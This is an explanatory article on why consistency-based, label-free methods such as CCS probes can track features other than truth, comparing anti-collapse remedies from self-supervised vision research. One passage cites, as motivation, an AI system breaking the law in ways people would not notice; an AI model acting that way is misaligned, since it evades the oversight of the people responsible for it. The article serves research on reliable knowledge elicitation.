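# Why non-degenerate consistency solutions can still track the wrong latent variable

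## What is a consistency objective, and what do anti-collapse remedies remove?

A consistency objective is a loss or reward that depends only on how a model's answers relate to one another, so it requires no supplied correct answers. For example, it might favour two probabilities that add up to one, or ten sampled solutions that end in the same number. Researchers use such objectives either to train a large language model itself or to train a probe while leaving the model unchanged. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the model's activations, the vectors of numbers the model computes while processing a text.

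In both cases, the hope is that answers that are consistent with each other will be true. Truth here is a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly but that a probe, a label set or a reward may come to track. Whether a character in a story believes a statement is also a latent variable, and so is whether most readers would agree with it.

Consistency objectives also have trivial solutions, since a model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly consistent. Researchers in self-supervised learning, where networks learn from unlabelled data, found the same problem with images and called it collapse. Several of their remedies now have counterparts in language model research.

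### Why do without labels

Developers usually shape a language model's answers with human labels, either example answers that people write or people's ratings of the model's own answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues describe how this can lead models away from the truth. A model that learns to imitate human text may pick up common misconceptions, and one that learns to produce highly rated text may produce errors that the raters cannot detect. Because these problems come from the training objective, the researchers did not expect larger models to fix them.

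In some fields, a computer can check answers automatically by comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution or running a program against tests. But Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that creative writing, open-ended questions and complex tasks with many steps have no such check, and that human review costs more as a model's reasoning grows longer. On problems at or above expert level, reviewers may need a model's help even to find the mistakes.

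*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) reports an experiment on pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, in which the task was to identify the man's. Human annotators' labels were perfectly consistent but only about 60% correct. A language model that used its own labels, chosen for how well they fitted together, reached 80% accuracy, which was as good as its result with gold labels (labels that researchers know to be correct).

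In that experiment the bloggers had stated their gender, so the results could be scored against those statements. The cases that motivate the research have no such record. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of detecting an AI system that breaks the law in ways people would not notice. If a label-free method followed the wrong variable there, people would have no labeled test set with which to discover the error.

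### The CCS loss

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), introduced by Burns and colleagues, is a compact example of a consistency objective. It turns each yes–no question into a contrast pair, which is the question completed once with "yes" and once with "no". Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, give the example "Are cats mammals? Yes." and "Are cats mammals? No." Here x⁺ denotes the first text and x⁻ the second. The language model processes each text, and CCS takes the activation vector at the last token (roughly, the last word).

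The two texts end in different words, and one is true and the other false. Only the difference in truth is of interest, so CCS subtracts the average activation of all the "yes" texts from each "yes" text's activation, then does the same for the "no" texts with their own average. After this normalisation, the two groups no longer form separate clusters. The probe multiplies the normalised vector by a vector of weights θ, adds a constant b, and maps the result to a number p between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the text is true.

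Training adjusts θ and b to minimise the sum of two terms, averaged over all pairs:

Consistency: [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

Confidence: min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The confidence term is zero when at least one of them is zero. CCS needs both terms because two probabilities of 0.5 make only the consistency term zero, and two probabilities of 0 make only the confidence term zero.

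| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything has a consistency loss of zero and a confidence loss of 0.25. One that outputs 0 for everything has a confidence loss of zero but a consistency loss of 1. If a probe gives both halves of a pair the same number, the lowest total loss it can reach is 0.20, when that number is 0.4. Confident and opposite answers bring the total close to zero. The constant outputs are degenerate solutions because each does well on one term of the objective while carrying no information about the input. A non-degenerate solution is one whose output varies with the question.

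Answering "yes" to every question is also a degenerate solution, and neither term penalises it, because the loss is zero when p(x⁺) = 1 and p(x⁻) = 0 for every question. Normalisation blocks this solution by giving the "yes" texts and the "no" texts the same average, so no choice of θ can put all the "yes" texts on one side and all the "no" texts on the other.

This works best when "yes" is the right answer about half the time, so Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets. If "yes" were always right, subtracting the average should remove information about the statement's truth along with information about the word "yes". Canavan and colleagues tested CCS on unbalanced sets of solutions to school mathematics problems. As expected, it did significantly worse when every training solution was correct. To their surprise, it did about as well as on a balanced set, or better, when every training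 solution was incorrect.

The last two rows of the table have the same loss although they give opposite answers. CCS sorts statements into two groups without determining which group is true. For their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy. They also described a way to identify the true group without labels, provided the model can handle conjunctions. If two statements fall in different groups, the statement "both are true" must be false, so the group it falls in is the false one.

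CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five language models. Asking the models directly, with their outputs adjusted so that each answer came up equally often, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on gold labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues' intuition was that CCS works because truth has "consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy", where a feature is a property of the text that the activations encode. A later proof that arbitrary features can satisfy the loss counts against this intuition.

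Some evidence suggests that CCS was finding more than the quirks of one dataset. A probe trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets. Adding absurd questions and answers before the prompts cut the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. But adding correct answers lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy by a similar amount, so it is unclear whether the model was imitating falsehoods or responding badly to an unusual prompt.

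The confidence term does more than exclude the 0.5 solution. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes on each term separately, using activations from Llama-2-7b and a symmetric version of the confidence term. On the Amazon reviews, the confidence term alone gave 94% accuracy and the consistency term alone gave 67%. Accuracy was 64% when they kept only the consistency term and blocked the 0.5 solution by fixing the length of θ and discarding directions in which the data do not vary.

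Their geometric explanation is that a probe needs a direction along which the activations vary a lot to get probabilities near 0 or 1, so the confidence term pulls it towards the most salient features, meaning those that stand out most. This pull helps the probe find truth when truth is the most salient difference between the halves of a contrast pair, but otherwise draws it towards a different feature.

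### Collapse in joint-embedding learning

In image research, the problem arises in joint-embedding learning. The training program makes two views of each image, for example by cropping it at random in two places and shifting the colours. An encoder network turns each view into an embedding, a vector meant to summarise the content. Training adjusts the encoder to make the two embeddings similar, on the assumption that whatever survives cropping and recolouring is probably what the picture shows.

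An encoder that maps every image to the same vector achieves a perfect match. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, call this complete collapse and distinguish it from dimensional collapse, in which embeddings vary but occupy only a few of the available dimensions (a low-rank solution). Dimensional collapse is a matter of degree, and an encoder that keeps three dimensions out of a thousand still carries some information about the image. An anti-collapse remedy is any added term, constraint or training procedure meant to exclude constant or low-rank solutions.

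*VICReg* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) writes the two exclusions directly into the loss. Its variance term penalises any embedding dimension whose standard deviation across a batch of images falls below 1, which discourages constant embeddings. An encoder could still satisfy this term by copying one varying number into every dimension, so a covariance term penalises dimensions that vary together.

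With negative examples, the loss pulls embeddings of two views of one image together and pushes embeddings of different images apart. A constant encoder cannot separate different images because it gives them all the same embedding. SimCLR takes the embeddings of other images from the current batch, while MoCo keeps a store of them. Bardes and colleagues consider the need for so many comparisons the main drawback.

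Other methods change the training procedure but leave the constant solution in place. In SimSiam, one branch of the network serves as a fixed target at each step, and no gradient flows back through it (the stop-gradient). In BYOL, the target comes from a second network whose weights are a slow running average of the first one's. A constant output would still match a constant target perfectly, but in practice training seldom reaches that solution. Bardes and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody clearly understood why.

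Balestriero and LeCun prescribe the whole distribution of the embeddings, an isotropic Gaussian, which is a round cloud with the same spread in every direction. They add a term, SIGReg, that projects a batch of embeddings onto many random lines and penalises any departure from a bell curve on each line. They argue for a round cloud because nobody knows in advance what the embeddings will be used for, and unequal spread always makes performance worse on some later task. This argument applies equally to every direction, so it gives no reason to prefer one feature over another.

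Even as a guard against collapse, SIGReg is weaker in practice than in theory. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) built batches of 256 embeddings that had 64 coordinates but occupied fewer than 64 dimensions, and optimised them to score well on SIGReg. SIGReg accepted all the batches that occupied only 48 dimensions and 90% of those that occupied only 32. Using more random lines did not help, but larger batches did. Their replacement test, which checks the embeddings' lengths and the angles between them, rejected every collapsed batch that SIGReg had accepted.

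### Counterparts for language models

Each remedy has a rough equivalent in label-free work on language models.

| Remedy for images | What it excludes | Counterpart for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Variance and covariance terms | Constant embeddings; dimensions that duplicate one another | Confidence terms, which penalise 0.5 everywhere |
| Negative examples | One embedding for unrelated images | Contrasting answers, which cannot all be true |
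| Stop-gradient, slow target networks | Some training paths that lead to collapse | Penalties for leaving a frozen reference model |
| Prescribed embedding distribution | Any spread other than the target | Balanced labels, half "yes" and half "no" |

The parallels are loose. For example, a CCS probe has a single output, so no second dimension can duplicate it and a covariance term is unnecessary.

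Wen and colleagues search for labels that a language model can predict from one another. Giving every example the same label would score well, so they add logical rules about contrasting answers: two different answers to a mathematics problem cannot both be correct, and two responses cannot each be better than the other. Taken literally, the first rule prevents the method from labeling every answer "true" but still lets it label every answer "false".

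*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) openly borrows from the image methods. It deals with rewards for agreement, including majority-vote rewards, which go to sampled answers that match the model's most frequent one. Related rewards for certainty can drive a model to produce repetitive strings. One version of the remedy, modelled on SimCLR, rewords each question and rewards answers to one wording for matching the most common answer to the other. A second version, modelled on BYOL, takes its target answers from a slowly updated copy of the model. Training was stable with both versions, but a wrong answer still earns the reward if it is also the most common answer to the other wording.

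A frozen target can also be a set of answers. *Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning* (2026) warns that rewarding agreement can lead a model that marks objects in video to mark nothing, since empty outlines agree perfectly. Its remedy is to compute a consensus beforehand with an earlier version of the model and reward agreement with that consensus.

The more common remedy is to penalise distance from a reference model. Yang and colleagues describe the standard form, in which training maximises the reward minus a multiple of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. This penalty discourages giving one answer to everything, which would be far from any reasonable reference model, but it does not discourage a misconception that the reference model already repeats.

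### Information about the input and information about truth

All these remedies require the output to depend on the input in some way, but that dependence need not involve truth. Suppose half the statements in a set are true, and a story character is right about half of the true ones and half of the false ones. A probe that follows the character's beliefs outputs "true" for half the statements, so its outputs are perfectly balanced. It gives confident and opposite answers to the two halves of each contrast pair, so its CCS loss is close to zero. Yet its output carries one bit of information about which statement it received and zero bits about whether the statement is true.

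Fry and colleagues found something similar in practice when they trained CCS probes on two parts of UnifiedQA, using questions from a reading test. The probe on the encoder, which processes the input, was 52.3% accurate, barely better than a coin toss. The probe on the decoder, which produces the answer, was 97.8% accurate, even though its outputs looked far less confident. The researchers concluded that nobody should read the probes' outputs as probabilities.

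Das and Chaudhari use "collapse" more broadly, to describe features that are predictable from one view to another but carry too little information about the task. When the task is to find out what is true, a probe that tracks the character's beliefs would count as collapsed. A remedy could detect this only with some information about the task, and the only such information available to the remedies in the table is the form of the questions and, at most, the share of "yes" answers.

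## How many solutions are left once collapse is ruled out?

Excluding constant answers still leaves an enormous number of ways to answer "yes" or "no" to a set of questions. Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy the CCS loss, but *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that any yes–no feature of the questions can satisfy it perfectly. Adding more logical constraints, or several probe outputs that must not duplicate one another, rules out some solutions but does not single out truth.

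### Every labelling has a probe with zero loss

Let h be any labelling that assigns "yes" (h(q) = 1) or "no" (h(q) = 0) to each question q.

**Theorem 1.** The probe with p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q) has zero CCS loss on every contrast pair, and its answer to each question is h(q).

The proof substitutes these values into the two terms of the loss:

Consistency: [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0

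Confidence: min{h(q), 1 − h(q)}² = 0

The confidence term is zero because h(q) is either 0 or 1, so either p(x⁺) or p(x⁻) is 0. CCS computes the probe's answer by averaging p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). Both equal h(q), so the probe's answer is h(q).

The proof does not depend on what h means. A real probe cannot output exactly 0 or 1, because its last step maps every number to a value between them, but it can get arbitrarily close. Outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 give a loss of 0.0001, whatever the labelling.

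Suppose a researcher asks four questions and adds two things to each prompt. One is the opinion of a character, Alice, who is right half the time. The other is a random word, "banana" or "shed", placed after both halves of the contrast pair. Three different probes then have the same loss:

| What the probe follows | Is copper a metal? | Is Lisbon in Spain? | Is seven prime? | Do spiders have six legs? | CCS loss |
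|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | yes | no | yes | no | 0 |
| Alice's opinion | yes | yes | no | no | 0 |
| Random word ("banana" = yes) | yes | no | no | yes | 0 |

The third probe has to output 1 for "yes" with "banana" and for "no" with "shed", and 0 for the other two combinations. Both halves of a pair contain the same word, so a probe that output 1 whenever "banana" appeared would give both halves of a "banana" pair 1, and the consistency loss would be 1.

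Four questions have 2⁴ = 16 labellings, all with zero loss. Six of them are balanced, with two "yes" and two "no" answers. These are the three rows of the table and the same rows with "yes" and "no" swapped. For 100 questions there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ labellings, of which about 1.0 × 10²⁹ are balanced.

Identifying one labelling of 100 yes-or-no questions takes 100 bits of information, and knowing that exactly half the answers are "yes" supplies fewer than four of them. Even those few bits are information about the labels, and *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that CCS is not truly unsupervised if it depends on balanced datasets.

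### Imperfect probes have equally good rivals

Trained probes never reach zero loss, so Theorem 1 leaves open whether a probe that follows truth would get a lower loss in practice than its rivals. The second theorem rules this out, at least for probes of unrestricted form.

**Theorem 2.** For any probe p and any labelling g, there is another probe that has the same loss as p and gives the answers in g.

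To build the new probe, compare p's answer to each question with g(q). Where they agree, keep p's two probabilities. Where they differ, replace each probability with one minus itself. Farquhar and colleagues write this with a continuous version of exclusive-or, the logical operation that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1:

a ⊕ b = (1 − a)b + (1 − b)a

The operation a ⊕ b gives a when b is 0 and 1 − a when b is 1. If f(q) is p's answer to question q and g(q) is the answer the new probe should give, the new probe is p′(x) = p(x) ⊕ [f(q) ⊕ g(q)]. The bracket equals 1 when f(q) and g(q) differ, which flips p(x).

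On a flipped pair, the consistency term becomes [(1 − p(x⁺)) − p(x⁻)]². This equals the old term, [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]², because the expressions inside the brackets differ only in sign. But the original confidence term can change, since it looks only for probabilities near 0 and ignores those near 1. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason for this downward bias and replaced the term with a symmetric one:

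Symmetric confidence: min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻)}²

Flipping a pair only reorders the four numbers in the brackets, so their minimum stays the same. For example:

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Answer | Consistency | Original confidence | Symmetric confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | yes | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | no | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

With the original term, the flip raises the total loss from 0.02 to 0.05. With the symmetric term it stays at 0.02.

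The construction fails only when a probe gives both halves of a pair the same probability, because its averaged answer is then exactly 0.5 and flipping doesn't change it. The theorem therefore applies only to probes whose averaged answer is above or below 0.5 on every question. For any such probe, whatever its loss, there is a probe with the same loss for each of the other labellings.

### Adding more rules of logic

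CCS uses a single rule, that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values, but researchers can add others. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky, 2023) made CCS fully unsupervised by using the logic of conjunctions, which Burns and colleagues had proposed for telling the true labeling from the one with every label flipped.

Suppose the rules cover every "and", "or" and "not", and that there are k logically independent propositions, meaning that the truth values of some never determine those of the others. A valuation assigns true or false to each proposition, and the rules then determine the truth value of every compound statement built from them. There are 2ᵏ valuations, and they are exactly the labellings that obey all the rules.

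Three propositions yield 256 compound statements that differ in meaning. These form 128 pairs of a statement and its negation, so about 3.4 × 10³⁸ labellings satisfy CCS's rule that the two statements in each pair get opposite labels. Only eight satisfy all the rules, one for each way of assigning true or false to the original three propositions. With 100 independent propositions, 1.3 × 10³⁰ labellings satisfy all the rules. Similarly, every possible ranking obeys Wen and colleagues' rule that two responses cannot each be better than the other.

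Asking for probabilities instead of true-or-false answers allows more solutions. Any probability distribution over the 2ᵏ valuations gives a solution that obeys every law of probability, as long as each compound statement gets the total probability of the valuations that make it true. Adding a confidence term that pushes every statement towards 0 or 1 only restores the original 2ᵏ solutions.

The extra rules do exclude some of the rivals in the table. If a random word determines the labels of two statements and their conjunction, the three labels obey the rule for "and" half the time. The chance of passing twenty independent tests is less than one in a million. The rules also exclude incoherent believers, such as a character who accepts two statements but rejects their conjunction.

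Truth-like features, which are features other than truth that satisfy the same logical constraints, pass all these tests. One example is the beliefs of a character who believes Lisbon is in Spain and reasons correctly from there. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect methods with richer rules to avoid distractions like the random word but remain vulnerable to simulated beliefs.

False beliefs can fit together as well as the facts do, even when the propositions are related. A defender of consistency could reply that few real propositions are independent, so a false belief requires more errors as a researcher asks more questions. For example, someone who puts Lisbon in Spain must also be wrong about Portugal's capital and about which border a traveller from Paris crosses last on the way to Lisbon. But these links between the questions come from geography, since logic alone does not determine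 that Lisbon lies in only one country. A researcher who adds them as rules is supplying facts about the world.

### Separating features without naming them

A researcher might try a probe with several outputs and penalise outputs that vary together, as VICReg's covariance term does, hoping that one output will track truth and another will track Alice's opinion. This penalty can stop two outputs from duplicating each other, but it does not determine which variable either output tracks.

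*Radial-VCReg* (2026) gives the full VICReg loss, which also includes an invariance term, the average squared distance between the embeddings of two views. Suppose each dimension has a variance of 1 and no two dimensions are correlated, so that the covariance matrix is the identity matrix I. Now rotate all the embeddings by the same rotation matrix U:

- A rotation preserves distances, so ‖Uz − Uz′‖ = ‖z − z′‖ and the invariance term does not change.
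- The covariance matrix becomes UIUᵀ = UUᵀ = I, so the variance and covariance terms do not change either.

The four questions show what this means for truth. Write "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1. Truth is then (+1, −1, +1, −1) and Alice's opinion is (+1, +1, −1, −1). Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new outputs:

(truth + opinion)/√2 = (1.41, 0, 0, −1.41)

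(truth − opinion)/√2 = (0, −1.41, 1.41, 0)

The rotated outputs also have mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0, so the loss is the same. The first output now represents what the truth and Alice's opinion have in common, and the second represents where they differ. Rotating by 90 degrees instead swaps the truth and Alice's opinion and flips the sign of one.

The argument holds only if the two features have equal variances. If one had variance 4 and the other variance 1, a 45-degree rotation would create a covariance of 1.5, which the loss would penalise. The covariance term would then favour the original directions, but that would still be no reason to regard the higher-variance one as truth.

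Without variance and covariance terms, even more solutions remain. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts the embedding of one input from the embedding of a related one. *Social-JEPA* (2026) notes that when its prediction error is zero, any invertible linear map of the embeddings keeps the error at zero, provided the predictor changes to match. In two dimensions, such a map has four adjustable numbers. Requiring unit variances and no correlation leaves only rotations, which have one adjustable angle, and reflections.

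In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) examine how much LeJEPA can recover at best. LeJEPA aligns two views while keeping the embeddings in a round Gaussian cloud. If the world's hidden variables are independent and Gaussian, and each has the same correlation ρ between one view and the next, the best possible embedding is always a rotation or reflection of the true variables.

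The proof works because nonlinear distortions make the views harder to align. A linear function of a hidden variable keeps the correlation ρ between views, while the quadratic part of any distortion has correlation ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. If ρ is 0.9, these fall to 0.81 and 0.73. LeJEPA therefore excludes every nonlinear distortion of the hidden variables as well as collapse, but it does not exclude rotations. Klindt and colleagues also proved that, within the class of worlds they studied, this guarantee holds only for Gaussian variables.

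Truth has two values and does not follow a bell curve, so a confidence term can separate truth and opinion from their mixtures. The 45-degree mixture above, for example, takes three values, and the term penalises its zeros because they correspond to probabilities of 0.5. But truth and opinion both remain as solutions, along with their mirror images.

Rotating bell-curve variables leaves their distribution unchanged, so separating them requires other information. In *DSReg*, Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) use the pattern of which measurements each hidden variable affects. If position affects one set of measurements and colour affects another, a mixture of the two affects both sets. So their method looks for the rotation with the fewest links between variables and measurements. They proved that this recovers every hidden variable, provided that no two affect exactly the same measurements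 and that no effects cancel out by coincidence.

Even then, the order and signs of the variables remain unknown. If the method recovered 1,000 variables and one of them was truth, there would be 2,000 candidates, because each variable could have either sign. Picking the right one takes about 11 bits of information, which must come from outside the method. That is far fewer than the 96 or so bits needed to specify a balanced labelling of 100 questions.

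### What a linear probe can express

The best objection to the two theorems is that they prove only that certain probes exist. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this. They add that a probe of the usual form may be unable to express a given labelling, and that training may never find one that does.

CCS uses a linear probe and classifies the answer to a question as "yes" when p(x⁺) is greater than p(x⁻). This happens exactly when θ·(x⁺ − x⁻) is positive, because the constant b cancels out. The probe therefore classifies each question by the difference between its two activation vectors, and it separates these differences with a flat boundary through the origin.

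Thomas Cover showed in 1965 how many labellings such a boundary can produce. For n points in d dimensions, the number is 2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)], where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The formula applies to points in general position, meaning that no d of them lie on a common flat boundary through the origin. For 10 points in 3 dimensions, the boundary can produce 2 × (1 + 9 + 36) = 92 of the 1,024 possible labellings.

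| Dimensions | Labellings of 10 points that a linear probe can express | Share of all 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 2% |
| 3 | 92 | 9% |
| 5 | 512 | 50% |
| 10 or more | 1,024 | 100% |

The restriction disappears once there are at least as many dimensions as points, provided the points are linearly independent. Language models usually have many dimensions (Llama-2-7b has 4,096), and Schouten and Bloem observe that probing datasets can easily contain fewer samples than that. With enough dimensions, a probe can express every labelling except the two that normalisation blocks, "yes" to everything and "no" to everything.

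To give a labelling a low CCS loss, a linear probe must express the labelling and also place the two halves of each pair at equal distances on opposite sides of the boundary. It can generally do both when there are roughly twice as many dimensions as questions.

A probe that uses only the difference within each pair satisfies the consistency condition automatically. Let s = θ·(x⁺ − x⁻), and let σ be the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. The probe assigns σ(s) to the first half of the pair and σ(−s) to the second, and these add up to one for every θ. The consistency term is therefore always zero and doesn't affect which direction the probe finds. Making θ longer pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, so any direction that gives a nonzero s for every pair can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

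The reply is stronger when researchers test the probe on new questions. If a standard CCS probe has fitted an arbitrary labelling of its training questions, there is no reason to expect it to answer new questions consistently. The serious alternatives are features that the model encodes the same way across questions, and there are far fewer of these than there are labellings.

Restricting the probe to be linear could have excluded the random word, because a linear probe cannot combine one direction for the word and another for the answer into the pattern it needs. The model must already encode the combination along a separate direction. But some of the probes that Farquhar and colleagues trained did follow an inserted random word, so the activations must have contained such a direction.

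### Inductive bias makes the choice

When many solutions fit equally well, a method's inductive bias determines which one it finds. Farquhar and colleagues mention the prompt, the optimisation algorithm and the choice of model as possible sources of this bias, and they know of no robust argument that any of them favours truth. The method may well find truth, but the loss does not explain why it would.

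Much of the bias in CCS comes from the confidence term, which pulls probes towards salient features. Schouten and Bloem measured this pull on film reviews. Probes trained with the confidence term alone had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the direction of greatest variance, where 1 means the same direction. Probes trained with the consistency term alone pointed almost entirely away from the high-variance directions.

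Schouten and Bloem also developed a method that ranks directions by how strongly the two halves of a pair contrast along them. On COPA, a set of questions about everyday causes and effects, the top direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second direction picked the correct answer 70% of the time.

When a language model searches for labels that it can predict from one another, the bias comes from its earlier training. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability according to the model, with each answer predicted from the ones before it. The paper proves that maximising coherence is the same as minimising description length, the number of bits needed to encode the answers using the model's predictions. If every labelling of 100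 yes-or-no questions were equally likely, each would take 100 bits and coherence would favour none of them. A labelling in which the model gives each successive answer a probability of 0.9 takes about 15 bits.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that the supervision is already present in the pretrained model. According to their main theorem, which covers learning from some labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, the method works when the model's predictions closely approximate the process that generates the correct labels. They leave part of the purely unsupervised case as a conjecture. They recommend a pretrained language model because it has learned from the largest available sample. But that sample is largely human-written text, so a widespread misconception can also have a short description.

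Wen and colleagues demonstrated this dependence with a task designed to make the search for mutually predictable labels fail. In each pair of poems, exactly one mentioned the sun, and they labelled that poem as the better one. These labels obey the rule that two poems cannot each be better than the other. But Llama 70B was unlikely to associate a poem's quality with the sun, and the search did no better than random guessing.

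## Did the remedies already select the wrong feature in self-supervised vision?

By 2022, researchers had shown that VICReg and SimCLR could prevent collapse and still produce embeddings that left out the object of interest. In one case, the embeddings encoded the background of a video and omitted the only thing that moved. These experiments are easier to interpret than those on language models because the researchers built the images and knew what each one contained.

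### A moving dot on a fixed background

In *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, Sobal and colleagues (2022) trained JEPAs on short synthetic videos. Each video has 17 frames of one dot moving around a square and comes with a record of each move (an action). The encoder turns every frame into an embedding. A second network, the predictor, uses the first frame's embedding and the 16 actions to predict the embeddings of the later frames. To prevent collapse, they used either VICReg's variance and covariance terms or SimCLR's negative examples.

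After training on a million videos, they froze both networks and trained a linear probe to read the dot's position from the predicted embeddings. They also added random pixels or photographs to the background as noise. The noise either changed every frame or stayed fixed throughout each video but differed between videos.

Both methods located the dot well when the noise changed at every frame but failed when the noise stayed fixed. Trying 100 hyperparameter settings for each type and level of noise did not prevent the failure. A network trained to reconstruct the pixels could still locate the dot with fixed noise up to 1.5 times as bright as the dot, so the frames contained the information needed to locate it.

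A variant with three dots and no noise shows the same preference. One dot stayed still during each video, one followed the recorded actions, and one moved at random. The table gives the probe's typical error in a square with sides of length 1.

| Training method | Stationary dot | Dot following the actions | Randomly moving dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 0.066 | 0.277 | 0.273 |
| SimCLR | 0.025 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
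| Pixel reconstruction | 0.026 | 0.021 | 0.182 |
| Predicting the action | 0.272 | 0.035 | 0.298 |
| No training | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.278 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.289 | 0.304 | 0.304 |

The dot that followed the actions was harder to locate with a network trained using VICReg than with an untrained one. SimCLR did better, but its error of 0.193 is about what a network could achieve from the dot's starting position alone. Even a network trained on the correct positions had an error of 0.180 for the randomly moving dot, whose later moves were unpredictable.

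### Why a fixed background satisfies the loss

Suppose two background pixels can each be +1 or −1, and four videos cover the four combinations. An encoder that copies these pixels produces the embeddings (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each embedding stays the same from frame to frame, so a predictor that repeats its input makes no errors. Each dimension has a standard deviation of 1, and the covariance between them is 0. All three VICReg terms are therefore zero, although the embeddings contain no information about the dot.

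SimCLR has the same problem. Its negative examples in this experiment came from other videos with different backgrounds, so the background alone was enough to tell the videos apart.

This argument shows that encoding the background is one perfect solution, but not that training would favor it over others. The dot's position is also perfectly predictable, since each action determines where the dot goes next. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis in two ways in *H-JEPA*.

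First, they proved that the problem affects every regulariser that depends only on the overall distribution of single embeddings, including VICReg's terms and SIGReg. The proof constructs an encoder that uses only the background. In one dimension, it could rank all backgrounds by brightness, convert each rank to a percentile, and map that percentile to the matching point on a bell curve. The embeddings then have exactly the distribution that SIGReg prescribes, and they never change within a video. The construction requires backgrounds to vary between videos, because otherwise the encoder would give every frame the same embedding, and SIGReg would penalise it.

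Second, they showed when the background has an advantage. No predictor's error can fall below the part of the next embedding that remains random given the current state and action. This part is zero for a fixed background but usually greater than zero for a robot arm that bumps into objects, so an encoder that represents the arm's motion has a higher minimum error than one that represents the background. In the dot videos, both solutions can reach zero error, so the inductive bias of training determines which one is learned.

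### Competing features in still images

Still images have no slow or fast features, but two views of the same image do share features. In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) built datasets in which two such features competed. For one dataset, they placed two handwritten digits on a canvas, kept the first at 20 × 20 pixels and enlarged the second. They trained one encoder with SimCLR and another with labels, then measured how well a linear classifier could recognise digits of each size.

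| Size of second digit | SimCLR: small digit | SimCLR: second digit | Trained with labels: small digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 98.7% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| 50 × 50 | 87.5% | 99.0% | 99.2% |
| 60 × 60 | 24.9% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| 80 × 80 | 20.3% | 99.4% | 99.0% |

An untrained network scored 16.5% on the small digit, so at the largest size SimCLR had learned almost nothing about it. This is feature suppression, in which a network learns one usable feature at the expense of another. Lowering the temperature, which gives more weight to the most similar negative examples, raised SimCLR's last score on the small digit to 39.9% but did not stop the decline.

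Another of their datasets measures how little added information can stop an encoder from learning anything useful about an image. They added a random number to each image as extra channels beside the red, green and blue ones, and gave both views the same number. A number of fewer than 15 bits was enough to leave the encoder's embeddings of small photographs with no useful information about the photographs themselves. Larger batches, a store of negative examples and losses that prescribe the embedding distribution did not prevent this. BYOL, which uses a slowly updated target network, was also affected in preliminary tests.

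Chen and colleagues explain this by saying that the anti-collapse part of the loss saturates. About 10 bits are enough to tell 1,024 images apart, so an encoder that has captured 10 easy bits gains little by also encoding an object's shape. Rewarding 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion images. A variational autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct its input, was much less affected by the extra bits.

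*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) proves a result close to the theorems about CCS. If an image's features are independent and uniformly distributed, then for each feature there is an encoder that discards it and another that preserves it, and both minimize the contrastive loss.

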